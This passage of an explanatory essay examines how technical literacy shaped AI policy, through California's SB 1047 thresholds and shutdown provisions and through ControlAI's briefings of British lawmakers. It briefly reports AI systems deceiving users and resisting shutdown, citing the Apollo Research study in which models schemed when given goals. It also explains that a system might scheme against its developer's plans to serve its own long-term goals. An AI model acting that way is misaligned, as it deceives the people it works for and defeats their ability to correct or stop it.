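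Yudkowsky and Soares also give SwiGLU as an example of a detail that policy people can ignore. It is a formula in Llama's feed-forward networks that multiplies two sets of numbers together, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. Yudkowsky once looked it up, found nothing in it that mattered to larger questions and didn't memorise it. He thinks newcomers should know how researchers found it. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several similar formulas in models of equal size. SwiGLU had a lower prediction error (1.636) than the standard formula (1.677). Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of these formulas and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

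Researchers have learned a little more about SwiGLU since Shazeer's joke. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed simplified two-layer networks and found that this kind of formula lowers the condition number, a ratio that affects how many steps training needs. With *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, the ratio grows in proportion to *n*/*d* without the formula but only to *n*/*d*² with it, so training goes faster. In experiments on larger models, the formula did little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. These findings help explain why such models learn quickly, but not what a particular model has learned. It still seems safe for policy people to ignore SwiGLU.

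The supplement contains a technical mistake that doesn't affect the book's argument. It describes each query in Llama as choosing among eight keys, when the model compares each query with one key from every token so far. The hundredfold claim about larger projects is more serious because it could distort a forecast, and someone who can do the mathematics would catch it. That person could also point out that many newer models use only a quarter or an eighth of their parameters for each token, so estimating their running costs from total parameters would give figures that are far too high. The rest of the group needs enough basic literacy to recognise that these are technical questions and ask that person.

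### The view that only insiders can judge the risk

Yudkowsky and Soares mention unnamed people who hold that only researchers at the cutting edge can know whether AI is likely to destroy humanity. This view has some merit, since people who train frontier models see results that their companies never publish, and Collins found that physicists knew things about their field that no outsider could have learned from papers. If the view is right, one transformer expert in a policy group wouldn't help much, because even that person would have to defer to the companies' researchers.

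Yudkowsky and Soares answer that experts who know something important can usually point to the formula or experiment that outsiders have missed. They can't recall a case in which experts claimed that their knowledge was entirely inaccessible to technically literate outsiders and turned out to be right. This is a good reply to an expert who offers only reassurance, but it works less well against one whose evidence is confidential. The same reply also applies to insiders who predict disaster without giving reasons. Nobody fully understands these models, but that doesn't by itself show that they will kill anyone.

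Insiders can also be wrong about simple things. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also in the supplement, describes how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of seeing how AI models reach their conclusions. The signatories included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack, who runs an AI startup. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Carmack later called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread the statement. A legislator with basic literacy could have spotted the error instead of believing the claim because of the eminent names behind it.

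## How California's SB 1047 defined the models it covered

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its drafts, committee reports, and letters from supporters and opponents are public, so anyone can trace which errors people found in a real bill and what they had to know to find them. The questions at the Washington conference couldn't provide this evidence.

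The bill's duties applied to "covered models". Before training one, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and have a way to shut the model down. The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty biological attack or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

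### The three thresholds

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed has two tests for new models and a separate rule for fine-tuned ones.

1. The developer must have used more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) to train the model.
2. That much compute must cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training starts. A new model counts only if it meets both tests.
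3. Someone who fine-tunes a covered model creates a new covered model by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The developer's duties for the new model then fall on whoever did the fine-tuning.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but it could have changed the dollar amounts only to adjust them for inflation.

Suppose cloud compute costs $1 per 10^18 operations, so 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. Model A below is imaginary, and Llama 3.1 405B is the Meta model described in the previous section.

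| Model | Operations | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | $38 million | Not covered, because it fails both tests |
| Model A after heavy fine-tuning by a second company | 4 × 10^25 | $40 million | A new covered model, for which the second company is responsible |
| Model A after light fine-tuning by a second company | 6 × 10^22 | $60,000 | No new covered model, and no duties for the second company |

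According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the most advanced models of June 2024 had used about a tenth of the compute needed for the bill to cover them. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) defends the threshold as a clear way to exclude models that tests had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. Compute is also a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training, whereas they can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists.

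The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Read literally, "in 2024" could have limited the compute test to a single year's models, a problem that a careful reader could find without any knowledge of AI. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the phrase was left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove it.

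By June, the bill no longer included the benchmark clause. The AI Alliance had complained in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill did not define the benchmarks. Wiener added the $100 million test to reassure small companies and announced it at a town hall, as Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. These changes made the definition easier to apply, but it would no longer cover a developer who found a cheaper way to build an equally capable model.

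### How little fine-tuning it takes

In the first draft, a "derivative" of a model included every modified copy, however much somebody had changed it, and the original developer had to consider what people might do with all of them. Wiener then proposed that a copy would stop being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used for the original training.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024), an AI researcher who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, showed why 25% was a strange figure. His example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that generated text calling the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang a lie. After somebody fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, it generated text stating that China had detained an estimated one million or more people. Under the 25% rule, Qwen's makers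 would have remained responsible for the new version's behaviour. Responsibility would have passed to someone else only if the fine-tuning had used more than 800 times as much compute.

Staff of the Assembly committee made the same point with different numbers. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. A threshold of a quarter of the original training was therefore far too high, though we can't tell from these figures how much fine-tuning would make a safe model dangerous, because a change in behaviour is much less than a new ability to build weapons.

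The committee replaced the 25% threshold with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, this is 30%, slightly more than before, and it drops to 3% only when the original training used 10^27. The committee knew that it hadn't solved the problem, and gave a new state agency the job of updating the number from 2027. The committee's staff had enough technical knowledge to see that the old figure was wrong, but nobody had the evidence to set a correct one.

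According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a further change for open-model developers meant that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and no agency could lower that figure. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups behind the bill.

The August text seems to contain a mistake in the same place. The $10 million condition also appears in the definition of a derivative, so a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the $60,000 version of Model A is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* treats the original developer as responsible for cheaply fine-tuned copies, and a court might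 have agreed. But almost all fine-tuning costs less than $10 million, so the gap could have mattered a lot. Spotting it takes careful reading and enough basic technical literacy to know what fine-tuning usually costs.

### One fact and several policies

The unnamed policymaker in *Techies Wanted* reportedly began to favour restrictions on open models after learning how little compute fine-tuning needs. Howard drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He wanted the law to regulate only deployed systems, meaning products and services that people build with models, and not the release of models. He argued that a developer can't guarantee a released model will stay safe, because anyone can change it within hours, and that a law demanding such a guarantee would end the release of large open models.

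Either conclusion can follow, depending on a person's values. Someone who most fears what a criminal could do with a fine-tuned model has a reason to restrict release, while someone who most fears a few companies controlling the technology has a reason to protect it. Howard admitted that rules for deployed systems would not stop someone who meant to cause harm, and called the choice "a values issue". The policymaker needed the fact to see that there was a choice, but a better grasp of fine-tuning would not have settled how anyone should vote.

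### Shutting down a model that other people have copied

The first draft required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", but did not specify which person. By May, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, was objecting that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, explained that developers no longer control a copy of an open model once somebody has downloaded it.

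This objection was correct, and understanding it takes only basic technical literacy. A model's weights are a file, and a developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Wiener said he had never intended to require that. In June, the Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", and the final bill applied the same words to the covered model itself.

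By the time Democrats on the U.S. House Science Committee wrote to Wiener in August, the bill no longer required developers to be able to shut down models running on other people's servers. They still warned him that kill switches would "decimate" the businesses that grow up around AI models, because nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. But companies can already turn off the models they run on their own servers.

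Developers also objected to an exemption for harmless models, which they could claim only by determining before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer has to train a model in order to test it. The AI Alliance asked the legislature to make the exemption workable. The committee accepted the criticism but removed the exemption altogether, which made the bill stricter because every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

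Other fixes depended on looking for loopholes in the bill's wording. The June draft exempted derivative models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a company could have avoided those duties by copying its own model to another machine. The draft also required developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. Committee staff looked the word up, worried that it might require only self-restraint, and replaced it with a prohibition.

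Howard was less convincing on the law than on fine-tuning. He argued that the bill would cover almost no large models, because a model that has only been pre-trained just predicts missing words and so doesn't produce outputs that "influence physical or virtual environments", as the definition of AI required. This reading seems doubtful, because predicted words are outputs and people can act on them. In a follow-up article in June 2024, he reported that committee staff had traced the wording to AB 2885, a bill meant to give several California laws the same definition. Howard pointed out that the definitions it was based on were all definitions of AI systems. The legislature kept the wording almost unchanged. The drafters wanted consistency with other laws, and Howard's research skill gave him no special insight into how a court would read the phrase.

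### Sponsors and opponents

Wiener is a lawyer and a former member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, and his work on the bill was mostly political. He published an outline and asked for comments in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill. By his account, he and his staff had hundreds of conversations with supporters and critics. He turned down advocacy groups that wanted to require companies to get a licence to train large models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes him defending the bill before a sceptical crowd at Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups and was one of his main opponents.

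In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and organising support. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund specialised in AI risk, Economic Security California Action came from economic campaigning, and Encode Justice, now called Encode, was a youth group. Calvin, who worked as a lawyer, was introduced on an 80,000 Hours podcast as having helped shape the bill. In its letter to the Assembly committee, Encode stated the compute and cost thresholds correctly and pointed out that President Biden's executive order on AI addressed the same kind of model. Writing this required understanding the definition, but not knowing how to train a model.

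By June, the coalition had 39 registered supporters, including AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, the Latino Community Foundation, and the California council of the Service Employees International Union, one of the state's large unions. The opponents also had wide connections. Alongside technology associations, the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association registered against the bill. Neither seems likely to have had its own view on the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Business lobbies often oppose bills together, and building such an alliance takes institutional knowledge.

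The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener called this categorically false, because the bill's penalty was for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie. Six weeks later he removed the perjury penalty anyway, which suggests that the claim was still hurting the bill despite his rebuttal.

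Other amendments responded to requests from Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open AI development. They had asked the legislature to define "reasonable assurance", the safety standard developers had to meet. They also argued that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. Anthropic (2024) had asked for a longer list of changes, and wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the new version was about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, but was not certain.

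Support in the Senate fell despite the amendments. The Senate voted 32 to 1 for the bill in May (Fortune, 2024), but the final vote there was 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that its strict standards would apply to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk.

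The first objection has some merit. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. The benchmark clause in the first draft would have covered some cheaper models, though probably not a small model built only for biology. Wiener dropped that clause and added the cost test, which addressed the startups' concerns but made the bill easier to attack as too narrow.

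The second objection is weaker for the particular harms the bill covered. At the town hall, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, the sponsor's parent organisation, pointed out that terrorism is already illegal and that this does not deter terrorists. Rules for high-risk uses affect hospitals and banks that want to obey the law, but they do little about someone who uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack.

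Newsom's veto message doesn't show how much these arguments influenced him. It mentions early on that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025) describes a fierce campaign by Silicon Valley and says that the veto echoed the industry's concerns. A better definition would have helped if Newsom found the technical case persuasive, but not if he wanted to protect the industry and needed a respectable reason for the veto.

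### The laws that came after

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group, according to the California State Senate. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it drops SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

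SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) along with the first training run. It has no test for a model's cost and instead places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

New York's legislature stayed closer to SB 1047 when it passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That text kept both the 10^26-operation and $100 million thresholds. It also covered models costing more than $5 million that were made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. New York later moved to a revenue test as well. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also focuses on large frontier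 developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of them, starting in 2028. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026.

Compute thresholds are a worse guide to danger than they were in 2024. Training thresholds do not count the compute that reasoning models use to work through a problem at length before answering. SB 1047 also left unclear whether a developer's later training of its own model, which now matters more, counted towards the threshold of 10^26 operations.

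Cheaper training would have let some capable models fall outside SB 1047. If the price in the earlier example fell to 50 cents per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations would cost $50 million. A model would then have needed more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, even though a model trained with 10^26 would be as capable as before. The Assembly committee anticipated this and noted that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold. Better training methods also weaken the compute test, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face had the opposite worry, that startups and universities would soon cross 10^26 and face rules meant for the largest companies. A cost or revenue test protects them, but it also lets a small company with a dangerous model avoid the main duties. The compute figure is still useful for identifying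 the few developers building the largest models before they begin training.

### The case for technical people in policy

In March 2024, a month after Wiener introduced the bill, 80,000 Hours argued that people with technical knowledge of machine learning, information security or computing hardware could help design and implement policies, and that many of them underrated how much they could contribute. It also listed law, communications and operations as valuable experience.

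SB 1047 supports the argument about design. People who knew how developers train and release models found faults in the 25% rule, the shutdown duty and the exemption, and none of the corrections required research skill. Basic literacy was enough to see the problem with the shutdown duty. Working out the scale of the fine-tuning problem took something closer to conversational literacy, since committee staff had to find the relevant figures and interpret them. Their report calls OpenAI's model "ChatGPT4", which confuses a product with the model inside it, but the calculation is sound.

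Opponents provided much of this advice for free, so a legislator has less need to hire technical staff to find faults and more need for someone who can tell which criticisms are accurate. The same coalition could send Wiener a true statement about downloaded models and a false one about prison, and both came from organisations that knew far more about AI than he did. A technical adviser in his office might also have caught the shutdown problem before February, when editing one sentence would have fixed it and avoided months of argument about a kill switch.

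*Techies Wanted* tells technical readers that most of the policy roles it recommends don't need an extensive political background. That is plausible for someone checking a fine-tuning rule, but less so for someone deciding which objections to concede. Hiring managers in AI safety complain that technically strong candidates often lack the institutional knowledge such decisions require. Wiener's concessions won over part of the industry, but the governor made the final decision. He objected to choosing models by size at all, so no correction to the thresholds could have met his objection.

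## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. In late 2024 it began to approach British lawmakers, most of whom had done little more with AI than ask ChatGPT for help with a speech. The fight over SB 1047, by contrast, included people on both sides who knew a great deal about AI. ControlAI's staff brief members of the House of Commons (MPs), the House of Lords (peers) and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, then ask them to sign a public statement about the danger of superintelligence.

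Leticia García Martínez leads this work. She trained in economics and international affairs, took a master's degree in philosophy and public policy, and has worked in policy consultancy, communications and research. She has written two detailed accounts of her meetings, one after about 70 briefings and the other after 140.

### The campaign and its statement

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. It had between 9 and 15 employees in 2025 and early 2026, about three of them full-time UK policy advisers, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. The advisers first looked for lawmakers with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so they began writing to lawmakers they knew nothing about, and kept writing to those who didn't reply.

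The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

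ControlAI showed a draft to some MPs and their staff, who had years of institutional knowledge, and all of them predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them, but by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. She now asks how many people a piece of feedback comes from before acting on it, and wants much more evidence before changing a message she considers essential.

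ControlAI now asks lawmakers to support a ban, but the statement doesn't mention one, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to supporting a ban. The statement's first sentence only reports what other people have said, and a Labour MP who signs it is asking a Labour government to do what it had already promised.

### What happens in a briefing

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk," because the lawmaker will ask how, and a policy adviser from a campaign group has too little authority to answer convincingly. She instead hands over the 2023 statement on extinction risk with its list of signatories, explains who the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI,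 Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers notice other names they recognise ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates").

She then explains that these people are worried because developers don't really understand the systems they train, and because companies are also building agents, which carry out tasks with little human instruction. To show that this can go wrong, she uses a study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and a newspaper article about the study. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. She also brings polling and press cuttings, because lawmakers want to know whether their constituents care.

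The meeting ends with requests for a signature and for introductions to colleagues. After one parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what they could do about the problem, García Martínez began bringing up practical next steps earlier in meetings.

She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in her first set of briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their staff knew slightly more, but an MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Lawmakers welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". She writes that they were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to.

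Their objections were often not about technology at all.

| What lawmakers or staff said | How García Martínez suggests answering | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes" | Give real examples of worrying behaviour by AI systems | Technical literacy |
| Company heads exaggerate AI's power to attract investors | Point to Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up millions in shares | Field context |
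| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Ask whether boards always prevent harm | How companies work |
| Nobody could even remove videos of suicides from the internet | Agree, and argue for acting before the technology is out | Political judgement |
| A system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme | Explain that it only has to work out that its developer's plan doesn't serve its own long-term goals | Technical literacy |

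A lawmaker with a computing background might well follow up on the last answer with a harder question about where a system would get long-term goals.

### The facts a briefer has to get right

García Martínez recommends the phrase "AI is grown, not built" because lawmakers can remember it and repeat it to constituents. The phrase accurately describes how models acquire their abilities, though the Grok episode showed that a company's written instructions matter too.

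The Apollo study needs a more careful explanation. *The Times* reported it under a headline saying that ChatGPT had tried to stop itself from being shut down. Researchers had instructed the models to pursue a goal and put them in situations where scheming would help, but had not told them to deceive anyone. If a sceptical MP asks "Did somebody tell it to do that?", a briefer should therefore answer "partly" and explain which part. A briefer who had read only the headline would probably say no, and the MP might repeat the mistake in a debate. To answer correctly, a briefer needs conversational literacy, or at least to have read one paper carefully.

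She also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said on a podcast that "maybe" researchers now understand 3% of how AI systems work. Nobody has measured this percentage, so the figure is an informed guess that a lawmaker could easily mistake for a research finding.

The comparison with bridges has a weakness that takes some technical knowledge to see. Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, so a regulator can ask to see the calculation. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for a highly capable AI system. In a ControlAI poll run with YouGov, 87% of people in the UK supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. For the most advanced systems, such a rule might amount to a ban. A lawmaker who favours regulation but opposes a ban would want to know this before using the comparison.

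When a question is beyond her knowledge, García Martínez makes it a rule to say "this isn't my area of expertise" and warn the lawmaker to treat her answer with caution. She also tries to say how certain she is of each claim. She argues that Parliament is full of people trying to sound confident, so admitting gaps makes a briefer more believable. The rule applies only outside a briefer's subject, and she expects advocates to know the details within it well. She gives US export controls as an example of a topic an advocate might know well but not completely. Following the rule also takes some literacy, because briefers must recognise which questions are beyond them.

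### Borrowed authority

ControlAI's advisers don't have to be experts themselves because they can point to the list of signatories. This adds an intermediary to Goldman's novice problem. A lawmaker who can't judge AI meets an adviser who may not be an expert either, and both rely on Hinton and Bengio. Her answer to the charge of hype is a version of Goldman's test for bias, since people who give up money to issue a warning are unlikely to be doing it for the money. Levy's account also fits the lawmaker who noticed Bill Gates, who is not an AI researcher, and trusted a new claim because it came from someone familiar.

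A list of supporters leaves out the experts who refused to sign, so a lawmaker can't tell from it how divided the field is. The list shows that prominent people consider the risk serious, but not that they favour any particular law. For example, Amodei's signature on a one-sentence warning is no evidence that he would support ControlAI's ban. An honest briefer has to know the dispute well enough to describe the other side when asked, which requires familiarity with the field more than an understanding of neural networks.

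### Counting the signatures

The two posts and the later assessment count different things.

- By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed.
- By February 2026, she had held more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and devolved members 22%.
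- By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three sat in Westminster, divided almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in devolved legislatures.

According to lgonza and the co-author, the conversion rate was about 48.5%. It covers only politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, so it excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting. If all 160 meetings had been with different lawmakers who had not yet signed, that rate would give about 78 signatures, so perhaps 47 of the 125 came some other way. Emails from constituents account for an estimated five to ten signatures.

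Lawmakers who agree to spend 45 minutes on AI risk are more likely than their colleagues to care about it, so the rate can't be applied to Parliament as a whole.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two suggests that later briefings persuaded a much larger share of lawmakers. If about 23 of the first 70 signed, then about 55 of the next 90 did, or 61%, though this overstates the change if some of the first 70 signed months afterwards. Practice may have helped, and so may the example of colleagues, which García Martínez emphasises. In her account, the first ten supporters were the hardest to find because signing felt risky. Support then grew steadily with each briefing until 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and the campaign spread with less effort.

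She writes that the message is now "spreading faster and faster". This may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament, but new signatures slowed from roughly eight a month to about five. ControlAI passed 100 signatures in December 2025, about a year after the campaign got going, and added about 25 over the next five months. Its advisers may have been working on debates and legislation by then, or most of the easily persuaded lawmakers may already have signed.

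The campaign has also spread abroad. ControlAI's chief executive, posting as Andrea (2026), reported that by March the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers in total, with one staff member each in Canada and Germany.

### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author call the British campaign one of the fastest and most efficient they found in recent political history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and counts some of ControlAI's staff among its founders. They disclose this, and say that ControlAI could comment on their draft. Its figures come from ControlAI's publications and staff.

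They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others. One collected pledges from voters and another from local councillors, while a third, run by the anti-poverty charity Results UK, counts lawmakers who joined parliamentary groups over 40 years. The other five can be compared with ControlAI's by number of MPs, a measure less favourable to ControlAI than counting all parliamentarians.

| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Duration | MPs per month |
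|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| ControlAI | Signed the statement | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |
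| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group with broad principles | More than 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |

ControlAI's 16 months run from December 2024. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would lower its rate to about 2.3.

The other campaigns had advantages that partly explain the gap. The People's Pledge had experienced Labour insiders, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask had a coalition of more than 100 organisations. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI still matched Zero Hour's pace with a subject most MPs had never considered, which is an achievement.

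lgonza and the co-author chose the eight campaigns themselves, for variety, and all eight were well known and fairly successful. They also rated how much each campaign asked of lawmakers. They rated both ControlAI's statement and Zero Hour's campaign "high", although Zero Hour asks MPs to back a specific bill. The Big Ask required MPs to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which is a very small commitment. These commitments have no common unit, so the ranking depends heavily on the raters' judgement. A fairer test would include every campaign of a certain kind in a given period, even the failures, and use raters with no connection to any of them.

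The Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act, and the People's Pledge helped bring about a referendum, but ControlAI's campaign has not yet changed the law.

### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In the one on 8 January, a peer asked the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent superintelligence from being developed in Britain and seek an international prohibition, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes the official record. The speech closely matched ControlAI's position, but it is hard to tell how much ControlAI contributed to it, because the peer had been interested in AI since reading a book on it decades earlier and also mentioned the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI doesn't let anyone switch it off.

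Ministers were polite and noncommittal. When Baroness Berger asked about superintelligence on 3 February, Lord Leong replied that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. Later in the exchange, he said the government would legislate "where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs. The amendment would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency that posed a "catastrophic risk". It would also have required data centres to install the necessary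 equipment and practise shutting down.

The amendment counted an emergency only if it involved an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre, which it defined as "made available" to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Read literally, this excluded a model that only its developer's own staff could use, even if the model had escaped their control. That is an odd gap for an organisation that wants to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it. As with SB 1047, finding the gap requires careful reading and knowing one basic technical fact, that developers run models themselves before releasing them.

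ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* also describes NC12 as defining superintelligence, but the text does not define the term. It requires regular government reports on AI systems that can escape human oversight and compromise national security, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'".

The Commons debated NC12 with dozens of other proposals on 16 June but never voted on it. MPs voted on three of the others, rejected all three and passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

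Sobel told the Commons that he has a degree in information systems (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). García Martínez found that a lawmaker's background in computer science affected a meeting more than their party did. But a technical background doesn't determine what lawmakers care about. Chi Onwurah, a former engineer who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, spent her speech that day on retailers, cloud providers and internet-connected devices.

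On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. It would make developing superintelligence a crime and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill's definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, covers AI that could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Developers could not calculate before training whether a system met this definition, as they could with SB 1047's count of operations, so much would depend on the bill's further provisions for monitoring and restricting earlier stages of development.

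*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. Unlike the statement, their letter endorsed a ban. The government refused to back it, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was considering narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

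### Access to ministers

Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, who can ask questions and propose amendments but can't make the government act. AI companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total. A meeting doesn't prove influence. ControlAI was also mostly seeking out backbenchers in this period, though it has briefed the Prime Minister's office.

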